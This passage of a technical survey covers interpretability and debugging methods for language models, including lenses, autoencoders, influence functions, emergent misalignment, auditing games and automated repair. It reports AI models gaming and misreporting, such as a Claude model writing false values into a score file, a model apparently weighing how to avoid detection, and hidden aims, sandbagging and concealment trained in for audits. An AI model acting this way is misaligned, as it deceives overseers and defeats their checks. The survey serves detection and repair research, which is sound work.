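lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Here W_U is the table that normally turns the final activation into token scores, norm is a rescaling step, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens is the same calculation without J_ℓ.

Averaging across contexts separates what the model is generally likely to output from what it outputs in one context. Suppose one direction raises the score for "spider" by 2 in every context, and another raises it by 6 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 6 in the rest. Their average effects are 2 and 0, so only the first direction counts towards "spider".

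Including later positions is also important, because a method that considers only the next token can easily miss information the model has looked up early. Nanda's commentary gives the example "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", where models appear to look up "basketball" at the word "Jordan", several words before they have to output it. At that point, "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but quite likely to come up soon.

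Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a case from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Someone had asked the model to improve a system's performance score, but it edited the score file instead. The word "realistic" appeared in the lens as the model wrote its decision to edit the file, and "manipulation" appeared as it entered the false values. Anthropic thinks "realistic" probably reflects an intention to make the numbers look plausible.

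That interpretation is reasonable, but the lens gives only a list of words, not how they are related. "Manipulation" could describe something the model intends, something it has noticed, or the handling of data. The edited file shows what the model did, but not why. The lens can also miss concepts that have no single-token name, and some of its lists make no sense. The lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers.

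### The J-space

Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that a few of these token directions can build:

h = Σ a_i v_i, with every a_i at least 0 and at most k of them above 0

Here v_i is the direction for token i, and k is usually no more than 25. The closest point in the J-space accounts for at most about 10% of the variation in real activations.

That small part strongly influences what the model can report. When the researchers split representations of concepts into a J-space part and a remainder, the J-space part made up only 6–7% of the variation. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 think of something from a category, such as a sport, and swapped the representation of its choice for that of an alternative. The alternative was among the model's five most likely answers 59% of the time when they swapped only the J-space part, but 5% of the time when they swapped only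 the remainder, with both changes scaled to the same size.

Information outside the J-space can still affect behaviour. Claude tracks the length of a line of text to decide where to break it, but the count doesn't appear in the lens while Claude does this. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens and Claude answered 46. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65, but didn't affect where Claude broke lines.

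To test more generally what depends on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active token directions at each position, over a range of layers. They kept the direction for any token that the intact model was about to produce, to avoid deleting the answer itself. In the most severe version, performance on two-step reasoning fell to nearly zero. Performance on translation, summarising, analogies and writing sonnets fell below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Performance on classifying sentiment, answering multiple-choice questions and finding answers in a passage barely declined.

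The model's performance on mathematics problems fell much less when it wrote out its reasoning than when it answered directly. This fits the earlier account of written reasoning, because the model could keep intermediate results in the text when it had less room for them internally.

The researchers describe the abilities that survived removal as automatic and those that were lost as flexible. The division isn't entirely neat, because removal hurt the model's ability to recall trivia but not to answer multiple-choice questions about facts. They acknowledge they can't predict which category a new task will fall into. This is a problem for monitoring, since a harmful behaviour that training reinforced often enough might also become automatic and never appear in the lens.

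### What the commentators disputed

The researchers borrowed the idea of a global workspace from neuroscience, where it is a small shared channel that makes selected information available to many specialised systems in the brain. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the J-space a landmark finding but question how closely it resembles the brain's workspace. In people, information enters the workspace all at once or not at all, and the first draft of the study didn't show that this happens in Claude.

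Anthropic then tested inputs that blended the names of two countries. The early layers represented the blend roughly in proportion. From about 38% of the way through the model, the activation settled on one country or the other. Dehaene and Naccache accept this as evidence of an abrupt transition. They also point out that the brain's workspace sustains itself through loops, which a transformer lacks within a single pass.

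In the same collection, Patrick Butlin and colleagues, who study possible consciousness in AI, accept that Claude has some representations with special access to report and reasoning, but they aren't convinced that these form a single connected system. The lens selects directions by their effects on later output, so their wide influence is not surprising. These directions could influence different processes by separate mechanisms and have little else in common. Butlin and colleagues also remain highly uncertain whether any of this involves conscious experience, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on that question.

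Nanda was more interested in whether the method works than in the comparison with the brain. He is convinced that models have an internal store of intermediate results and that the lens gives partial access to it. He and two junior researchers reproduced some of the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, but the tests involving poetry and arithmetic failed. He thinks mistakes in the replication or the model's weaker abilities could plausibly explain the failures.

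The replication also found that, on two-step questions, swapping the final answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. The directions for "France" and "Paris" may be related, in which case swapping France for another country also swaps part of the answer. Gurnee and colleagues had checked for this in Claude and found that swapping the intermediate step took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer, so this is less of a concern for Claude.

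The lens takes fairly little data and compute to build. According to Dehaene and colleagues' collection, building it from ten prompts works almost as well as using 1,000, and a version for a Qwen model with 397 billion weights took about an hour on eight high-end processors. Using the lens takes one matrix multiplication per layer. Nanda expects many false positives and would use it more to suggest explanations than to confirm them.

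### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a language model that researchers have fine-tuned to answer questions about activations in plain English. They insert an activation from the model under study into the oracle and ask, for example, what the model's input text was about. The training questions have known answers, such as the topic or sentiment of a passage or the words in it.

An oracle's fluent answer may reflect its training more than the activation. In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) tested whether such tools add anything to their training data by comparing one with a search method that requires no training. They stored about 26 million activations from Gemma 2 9B with the surrounding text. An AI agent looked up the stored activations most similar to the one being explained, guessed their common theme, subtracted the corresponding direction from it and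 searched again with the remainder.

In one test, the researchers averaged the activations over a summary of a bill in the US Congress and asked each method for the five main concepts. The search method covered more of the content and repeated itself less than the oracle. About 24% of the oracle's concepts were near-duplicates of earlier ones, and the share rose to 31% on Wikipedia passages. Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that trained methods don't yet extract insights beyond their training data.

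This is a useful challenge, but the comparison wasn't quite even. The search method did poorly on the bills until the researchers added legal documents to its database, which had contained few. They didn't retrain the oracle on the same material. They fairly consider it an advantage that a database can be expanded without retraining, but the comparison doesn't show how a better-trained oracle would do. They also tested only one oracle, on one family of models.

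### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that doesn't need known answers. It uses three copies of the same language model. The target model is the one under study, and its weights stay fixed. The verbaliser takes an activation h from it and writes a text. The reconstructor receives only that text and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation. Training rewards the verbaliser and the reconstructor for making ĥ similar to h. One simple way to measure similarity is:

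score = 1 − |h − ĥ|² / |h − h̄|²

Here h̄ is the average activation over many texts. A perfect reconstruction scores 1 and guessing the average every time scores 0, so the text has to carry information about this particular activation to score above 0. In one example, the method's description of Claude Opus 4.6 writing a couplet included a plan to end the line with "rabbit" before the model reached that word. Lindsey and colleagues had used attribution graphs to find similar planning in Haiku, which makes the description more believable, although Haiku is a different model.

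In another case, the verbaliser claimed that the text contained phrases such as "Wearing my white jacket", when it contained nothing of the kind. The training doesn't directly penalise false statements. Suppose an activation represents a first-person story about clothes. An accurate but vague description might score 0.70, while one with an invented white jacket might score 0.75 because it leads the reconstructor to a more similar activation. Training would then favour the invention. (These scores are made up, and Anthropic doesn't say what produced the jacket.)

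A text that scores well can also omit important facts, because the score depends on how much of an activation the reconstructor recovers, not on how much each part affects behaviour. Omitting something that accounts for 1% of the variation may lower the score by only 0.01, even if that part determines whether an agent deletes a file. The J-space swaps show that a small part of an activation can have a large effect.

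Claims about a model's internal reasoning are harder to check than the white jacket, which a reader can compare with the original text. When Claude Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, the descriptions indicated that it was considering how to avoid detection, but the transcript may contain nothing that confirms or refutes this. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions instead of relying on single claims, and tries to support them with other methods. It has used such descriptions in audits and to look for signs that a model recognises it is being tested.

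The method also takes a lot of compute. Training requires reinforcement learning on two copies of a language model, and each description is hundreds of tokens long. Generating a 300-token description for every activation from one layer in a 100,000-token agent session would take 30 million tokens.

### What each method can find

Of these methods, only a probe requires the investigator to choose a property in advance and collect examples of it. Probes are therefore poorly suited to discovering unexpected problems, but they can search millions of conversations for a known problem at a measured false alarm rate. They can also detect properties that no word describes well, or that the model uses automatically.

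An activation oracle needs a question, though the question can be as general as what the main concepts are. The same oracle can answer many questions without a new set of labelled examples for each. The Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders don't need a question. The lens can show how a calculation develops from layer to layer with little compute. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it showed 21, 42 and 49 in successively later layers of Claude Opus 4.5. An autoencoder is less practical for following every step, but it can express relations that a list of words can't, such as planning to hide something from a particular person.

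Written reasoning can also be read without deciding in advance what to look for, and it is the only method that shows a long plan in the order the model worked it out. It is the easiest method to use on an agent's whole session, but it can't reveal what the model worked out without writing it down.

An investigator who doesn't know what is wrong could therefore start with the written reasoning and the lens, then build a probe for whatever they suggest. For the edited score file, an investigator who saw the word "manipulation" might collect examples of falsified and honestly reported results, train a probe on them, and try it on new transcripts. An intervention could then test whether the model uses what the probe detects. Agreement between the lens and an autoencoder would be weaker support. Nanda expects their readings to be correlated because he thinks both rely on the structure of the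 model's vocabulary, so they could make the same mistake.

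## Debugging: finding the cause of a fault and repairing it

Suppose an investigator has followed up the edited score file and confirmed, with a probe and an intervention, that the model represented the file's figures as false. The model still has the fault. Debugging takes four steps: noticing the fault, reproducing it, finding its cause, and repairing the fault and checking again.

Written reasoning, lenses, probes and complaints from users all help developers notice faults. Developers reproduce a fault mostly through ordinary prompting, sampling many replies and changing the prompt a little at a time until they know what triggers it and how often. Circuits and text decoders can help them find the cause, although the cause they can most easily act on is often in the training data. The usual repair is more training, as with the K2 Team's loops.

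The final check depends on how reliably the developer can reproduce the fault. If the fault appears in one reply in 1,000, an unrepaired model has a 61% chance of producing 500 clean replies in a row. The developer would need about 3,000 clean replies to bring that chance below 5%. With a prompt that raises the rate to one in ten, 29 clean replies are enough, but they test the repair only on that prompt.

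### Tracing a fault to training data

Researchers could test whether a training example caused a fault by training the model again without it. They can't do that separately for billions of examples, so they use influence functions to estimate the result.

Training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss over N examples. If one example, z, gets a little extra weight ε in that average, the best weights shift slightly. Let f be the log-probability of the faulty reply. The rate at which f changes with ε is:

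influence of z on f = −∇f · H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) lists how fast the loss on z changes with each weight, and ∇f does the same for f. The Hessian, H, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how sharply that loss curves as the weights change. The extra emphasis on z shifts the weights along −∇L(z), and H⁻¹ makes the shift smaller in directions where the curvature is strong, because moving the weights there would raise the average loss more. Multiplying by ∇f converts the shift in the weights into a change in f. Removing z corresponds to ε = −1/N.

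Suppose a model has only two weights, ∇f is (1, 1), and H is diagonal with entries 1 and 100. Example A has a loss gradient of (−2, 0), and example B has (0, −10). Going by the gradients alone, B looks five times as influential as A. With H included, A's influence is 2 and B's is only 0.1, because changing the second weight would sharply increase the loss on the rest of the data.

H has a row and a column for every weight, so a model with 810 million weights would have an H with about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ entries. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) was the first work to apply the method to language models of at least that size, using an approximation called EK-FAC. EK-FAC treats each layer separately and replaces its part of H with a product of two much smaller tables, one built from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its outputs. A layer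 with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of H has a trillion entries, but the two small tables have only a million each. EK-FAC then corrects the scale of the product along each of its main directions. The researchers also added a constant to these scales (a tenth of the layer's average), because otherwise directions in which the loss is nearly flat would dominate H⁻¹.

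The formula assumes that the model has been trained to a minimum of its loss, which is usually not true of large language models. The researchers therefore checked their estimates against a substitute for full retraining, which puts extra emphasis on an example and penalises moving the weights far from their current values. They also studied pre-trained models smaller than the one behind the assistant whose answers they wanted to explain. Influence patterns changed a lot with model size, so they were unsure how far their conclusions applied to the larger model.

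Methods for estimating how training examples influence a model are easiest to compare on tiny models. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) used one with about 1.6 million weights. EK-FAC had the best balance of accuracy and computation. Its accuracy score was 0.61, or 0.52 when it used only the MLP weights. Another method, Arnoldi, gave poor estimates and needed about 120 times as much computation for each pair of examples.

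An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English queries in other languages. Anthropic investigated using natural language autoencoders, paired models that turn activations into text and back. In one case where Claude had answered in Russian, the text repeatedly described the user as someone whose first language was really Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, which paired English translations of prompts with responses still in the original language. Training on these pairs presumably made the model sensitive to signs that an English prompt came from a speaker of another language, because that sensitivity lowered the loss. A plain search for English prompts with Russian answers might have found the same data, so the autoencoders may only have saved time.

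### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Sometimes developers know which round of training introduced a fault but not what it changed in the model. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. They also trained a control model on the same insecure code, but with requests that gave a legitimate purpose for it, such as teaching. This model behaved well in their tests, so the code alone did not explain the change. They suggested that the difference was whether the answers implied malicious intent.

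*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) is the full paper behind OpenAI's car-advice example. It reports the same effect with bad advice in eight areas, including law, health and mathematics. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, where the model received only a score for each answer, so it couldn't have picked up the misbehaviour by copying the style of the training answers.

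To find out what had changed, they used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features and ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning. For each feature i they calculated:

change in i = average strength after − average strength before

The researchers took the 1,000 features whose activation had increased most and steered the original model with each one. They kept the ten that produced the most misbehaviour while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent, and confirmed that steering the misaligned models away from these features reduced the misbehaviour. They interpreted the features only after these tests, by reading the passages that activated them most. The strongest was the misaligned persona feature, which responds to speech by morally dubious characters and to jailbreaks in which the user asks the model to play one. Several of the others respond to sarcasm.

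Wang and colleagues found that the change in the persona feature perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models in their comparison. The feature also gave early warning, as it was more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad and the misalignment score was still zero. Visible misbehaviour appeared at 25% bad answers for health advice and 75% for code.

Their explanation is that the model learns to represent many kinds of character in pre-training. Training it on bad advice then strengthens its representation of a bad character, because doing so lowers the loss, and the model also takes on that character's other habits.

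The persona feature is only part of the cause. According to OpenAI, steering away from it suppressed almost all the misbehaviour in the model trained on insecure code, but not in one trained on bad legal advice. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* looked at features that fine-tuning had made less active. The feature whose activity fell most is normally most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. When the researcher strengthened it, misalignment fell below 1% in all the misaligned models, without making the answers incoherent. Fine-tuning had apparently weakened the usual assistant persona as well as strengthening a bad one.

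Another worry is that a feature found in a misaligned model may only describe the misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this by extracting the persona directions before the model is made misaligned, then comparing their effects with those of random directions. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the origin of such features. Steering four open models with individual features produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. The researchers then searched a million web documents from a pre-training collection for those most closely connected with the features, and repeatedly found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

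The misbehaviour was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues took the model they had trained on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After 35 steps of four examples each, the misalignment score was 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. (OpenAI's shorter account gives 30 steps, or 120 examples, and a score of 0%.) Training on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced the score to 0.5%, also after 35 steps.

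### Auditing games

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was fairly easy, because they already knew what the misbehaviour was, had prompts that produced it, and knew that a brief round of fine-tuning had caused it. In an auditing game, one group trains a flaw into a model, and investigators who don't know what the flaw is try to find it. The investigators often lack the other two advantages as well.

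In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran a game in which four human teams looked for a model's hidden aim. They had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit flaws in the system that scores a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. This aim led to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe and asking for tips. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered the aim, but the fourth, which could only send it prompts, did not.

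One team's failure doesn't prove that access made the difference. But prompting alone was also insufficient in a later game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, where the flaw was that models deliberately underperformed on tests.

Human teams can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore used an AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, to audit 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The researchers also trained each model not to admit to its behaviour. The investigator audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each audit and won if any of them was right.

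| Tool added to ordinary chat | Audits won |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the top three tools requires access to activations. Text completion makes the model continue a passage outside the chat format, and prefilling supplies the first words of its answer. In each case, a helper model wrote and ran many varied prompts. When the investigator wrote the prompts itself, these tools were no better than ordinary chat. Petri, an automated auditor that tries to provoke misbehaviour over several turns, found some behaviours that ordinary chat missed, but its summaries distracted the investigator from others.

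The five tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confession. On models with the stronger training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse with the same tools. This is discouraging, because a developer wouldn't know which kind of test model their own faulty model most resembles.

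Part of the problem was how the investigator used the evidence. For one model that quietly opposed AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in one audit out of 16 using ordinary chat. With sparse autoencoder features about regulation and criticism of governments, it succeeded in eight, because the features prompted better questions. For another model, which cheated on programming tests by hard-coding the expected answers, the features pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. The investigator, Haiku 4.5, was a fairly small model, and a more capable one might close some of the gap.

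Even when an internal tool helps, the investigator might have learned the same thing by asking the model better questions. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this on 720 small models that made yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Some models explained their rule honestly, some gave a false explanation, and the rest had no training in explaining it. When the explanations were honest, prompting did at least as well as any internal tool. When they were false or missing, gradient-based methods improved predictions of the models' decisions by 3 to 5 percentage points, but sparse autoencoders, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

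Anthropic also tried natural language autoencoders on the chocolate-loving version of Haiku, this time with an AI auditor. Earlier tools had helped the auditor find the model's hidden aim by tracing its odd habits back to the training data. Without access to that data, the auditor found the aim in 12–15% of attempts with the autoencoders and in less than 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

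Developers can repeat an audit that has only a 13% chance of success. If attempts were independent, ten of them would include at least one success 75% of the time, compared with at most about 26% at the lower rate. In practice, attempts with the same tool will tend to fail for the same reasons. The developer would also have to tell any correct answer from the wrong ones, although checking a specific suspicion is usually easier than thinking of it.

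The flaws in all these games were deliberate, and fine-tuning for a single flaw may leave unusually clear traces. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested three of the same kinds of tools on behaviours that had arisen naturally and found no benefit.

### Automated repair

AI agents can also attempt the repair. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports a trial on ten kinds of failure that have public tests. The failures included deception, hallucination, power seeking, compliance with jailbreaks, and sycophancy, where a model gives up a correct answer to agree with the user. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel on a small open model. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one processor, received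 the model's scores, and repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The rules forbade training on test questions or copying answers from a stronger model.

For each test, the researchers measured how much of the gap between the original score and a perfect score the training had closed:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 therefore counts as 0.5. The researchers combined the results from three to five tests by taking the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n values. If three tests give 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.25, but the geometric mean is 0.17. If any test shows no improvement, the combined score is zero, so an agent couldn't win by doing very well on one test and ignoring the others. They also disqualified methods that clearly made the model worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

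The agents made progress on all ten failures. For each failure, their top-scoring methods also beat the untrained model on a further test that the agents never saw. The methods the researchers selected for further checks usually reduced the failure in Petri's conversations too, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is fairly strong evidence that the agents had done more than memorise the tests.

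For comparison, 28 safety researchers spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions were uneven. The people submitted one idea without seeing any results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts and so partly reflects luck. A monitor also flagged 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In most of these cases, the agents reran the same method to try to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues did not include any of the flagged methods in their reported results.

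In a more ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5's best solution used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model. But Sonnet 5 had been optimising performance on Petri, so this score is weaker evidence than a result from an independent test would be.

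These agents could go from a measured failure to a training method without establishing what had caused the failure. When Chen and colleagues let them optimise for a single test instead of several, the improvement didn't generalise. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvements lasted through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Patch or repair?

A patch suppresses a fault in the situations the developer checks, while a repair removes whatever produced it. In the earlier notation, both lower F(s, D₀), the fault rate in the tested situations, but only a repair changes z, the internal property that determines whether the fault occurs. Developers therefore can't tell from a drop in F(s, D₀) whether they have repaired the fault or only patched it.

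Further training on harmless conversation can appear to cure emergent misalignment without fully removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code, then on 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless conversation, after which it passed the usual tests almost perfectly. They then asked the same questions with an instruction to write each answer as a Python string, which made the prompt look like the original coding data. The rate of misaligned answers rose about tenfold, to 0.41%, while GPT-4o without the additional training gave none.

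That is still a low rate, about ten answers out of 2,400 if it pools the three models they trained. The effect was much larger when they mixed the good and bad examples instead of training on the good ones afterwards. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the usual test, but 22.3% of the time with the Python instruction. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model behaved well when someone said they were bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the person was bored on a fishing trip.

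Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, in which developers add an instruction during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected. This is meant to make training less likely to change the model's general character. Without such an instruction, their training data led GPT-4.1 to give its name as Hitler in 31% of answers to prompts in a particular format. When the training data included the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", most of the resulting models almost never did so. But when the same instruction appeared in a prompt after training, the rate was close to 100%. Even the opposite instruction, never to adopt unexpected characters, often made the models give the name Hitler again.

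The earlier control model, GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code "for educational purposes", had a similar weakness. It behaved well in ordinary tests, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt mentioned preparing materials for a class. In all these cases, the model had learned to misbehave in a narrower range of situations. The methods can still be worthwhile, since they often reduced the rate of misaligned answers even with a trigger present. The danger is that developers may take a clean test score as proof that the fault has gone.

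To tell a patch from a repair, developers can therefore test the model on prompts that resemble the data that caused the fault, if they know what that data was. They can also check for other effects of the same cause. Both of the models that Wang and colleagues retrained nearly stopped giving malicious answers, but the one retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code afterwards than the one retrained on secure code. The health advice seems to have suppressed the spread of the fault more than it suppressed the original habit of writing insecure code.

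Internal measurements can also help here. If the persona feature became strongly active again whenever a prompt looked like code, that would suggest the fix was only a patch, even if the model rarely wrote anything bad. As with Hubinger's gold coins, the measurement is useful only if developers haven't trained against it. Developers could also retrain the treated model on a few of the original bad examples. If the fault came back after 20 examples, but an untouched model needed 2,000, much of what produced it was probably still there.

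The strongest test is to return to a copy of the weights from before the fault, correct the data and repeat the training. For the Claude language fault, that would mean translating the leftover responses or removing those pairs. If the new model never answers English queries in Russian, even when the prompts contain traces of translation, the faulty pairs were almost certainly the cause. Retraining is affordable after a brief round of fine-tuning but very expensive if the data entered early in pre-training.

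The repair also depends on which cause the developers are trying to remove. Deleting the 6,000 insecure coding answers would prevent that case of emergent misalignment, but it would leave the villainous characters that GPT-4o learned in pre-training, and another bad dataset could strengthen them again. Removing every villain from the pre-training text would be impractical, and a model that knew nothing about malicious people might be worse at recognising them. Developers will probably have to leave these characters in the model and keep checking which kinds of training and prompts bring them out.

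## Whether explanations help to predict behaviour

Researchers often judge an explanation of a model's behaviour by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do when its input changes, a standard called counterfactual simulatability. They use this test because the true cause is usually unknown, so they can't check the explanation against it directly. For example, a developer who thinks that training on insecure code strengthened a bad persona in a model will expect the misbehaviour to return when a prompt looks like code. If it does, the explanation deserves more trust.

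### Scoring an explanation by its predictions

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, give the example of a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. A reader would expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. If it answers "no", the explanation has given the reader a wrong idea of how the model works. To score an explanation, they collect related questions, keep the set C where the explanation implies an answer, and calculate:

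precision = number of questions in C where the model gives the implied answer / number of questions in C

generality = 1 − average similarity between pairs of questions in C

Suppose a researcher writes ten related questions, the explanation implies an answer to eight of them, and the model's answer matches the implied one on six of those eight. The precision is 6/8, or 0.75. Generality is low if the eight questions are nearly the same, so an explanation that covers only rewordings of the original question has low generality even if its precision is high.

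"Do Models Explain Themselves?" tested whether people could use GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's explanations of their answers to predict how the models would answer related questions. On yes-or-no questions, about 80% of these predictions were correct, and explanations that people found more convincing did not lead to more accurate predictions. For example, GPT-4 said a BLT would be hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't often eat pork, then said that pork belly would not be hard to find there. These models are old, but the example is still a good reason not to trust an explanation just because it sounds sensible.

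A reader might guess the answers correctly without the explanation, so high precision doesn't prove that the explanation helped. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor therefore guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The difference in accuracy measures what the explanation added.

Predictions also differ in difficulty. A developer can estimate the fault rate on more inputs of a familiar kind, F(s₀, D₀), by sampling, without an explanation. Predicting the effect of an edit to a prompt is harder, but the developer can check the prediction by running the edited prompt. The hardest predictions concern a new setting or a successor model, F(s₁, D₁), where there may be nothing to run yet. Explanations would be most valuable there, but most of the evidence on whether they help comes from edited prompts, because researchers can check those predictions.

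### How CHIVE finds odd behaviour and its causes

Earlier tests mostly planted a known cause in the prompt, such as a hint about the answer. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues published CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), an automated procedure that starts from odd behaviour in ordinary use:

1. The model under study answers several thousand prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
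2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the answers and picks out surprising behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising that behaviour.
3. An investigating agent edits the prompt to test possible causes, usually 5 to 15 times, and measures how often the behaviour occurs in 30 new answers after each edit.
4. A separate judge scores how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

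In one case, Google's Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing a function called randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by max, rounds down, and adds min, so randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers, for example as 2 to 9. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

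Other edits made the explanation more precise. With the names "upper" and "lower", the error rate was 57%. When the agent replaced only one of the original names, the rate was 7% or 17%, depending on which name it replaced. With a comment stating what the parameters actually did, the rate fell only to 73%. When the function appeared without the surrounding script, the rate was 93%, so the rest of the script wasn't the cause. Gemma seems to have relied on what the pair of names suggested, even though it had traced the arithmetic correctly a few lines earlier.

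The researchers turned such experiments into claims that a given edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. True claims came from edits that had changed the rate by at least 50 points, and false ones from edits that had changed it by at most 15. Each rate was based on 30 answers, so the standard error of the difference between two rates is at most about 13 points, and chance alone is unlikely to produce a 50-point change. The false claims were plausible, because the investigating agent had thought each edit worth trying.

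### Three tools and no improvement

A predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the transcript and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It had only the transcript in the baseline, but in the other versions it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural language autoencoder or a sparse autoencoder. The table covers 1,294 claims about Gemma and gives the chance that the predictor assigned a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one, where guessing would score 0.5.

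| Predictor | Transcript only | Activation oracle | Natural language autoencoder | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two tools made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B. The researchers also varied the number of calls and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, but neither helped.

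The tools' outputs almost always mentioned both the behaviour and the thing the edit would change, but both were usually already in the transcript given to the predictor. Predicting the edit's effect required knowing whether one caused the other. The natural language autoencoder's text stated this causal link for only three of 479 sampled true claims. Vaguer clues appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, so they contained some information, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised its score by just 0.001.

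The tools did change the predictor's answers, usually towards saying that an edit would have no effect. With the natural language autoencoder, Opus 4.8's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones. In one example, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name that appeared in the prompt only as the default value for a different tool. The autoencoder's text was about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

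Written reasoning can also leave out the cause. When Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14, it picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, every time and reasoned that it was a big hit. When the agent moved the show to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 answers.

Karvonen and colleagues also question how much the tools help people think of explanations. They described the fault in which Claude answered English queries in Russian to an older model, Claude Opus 4.1, without giving it any tool's output. In nine of ten attempts, its first guess was the right cause, the faulty training data. Opus 4.5 did less well, naming the right cause in its first three guesses in six of ten attempts. A good guesser could therefore have suggested the cause without looking inside the model.

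### Pando: finding a planted rule

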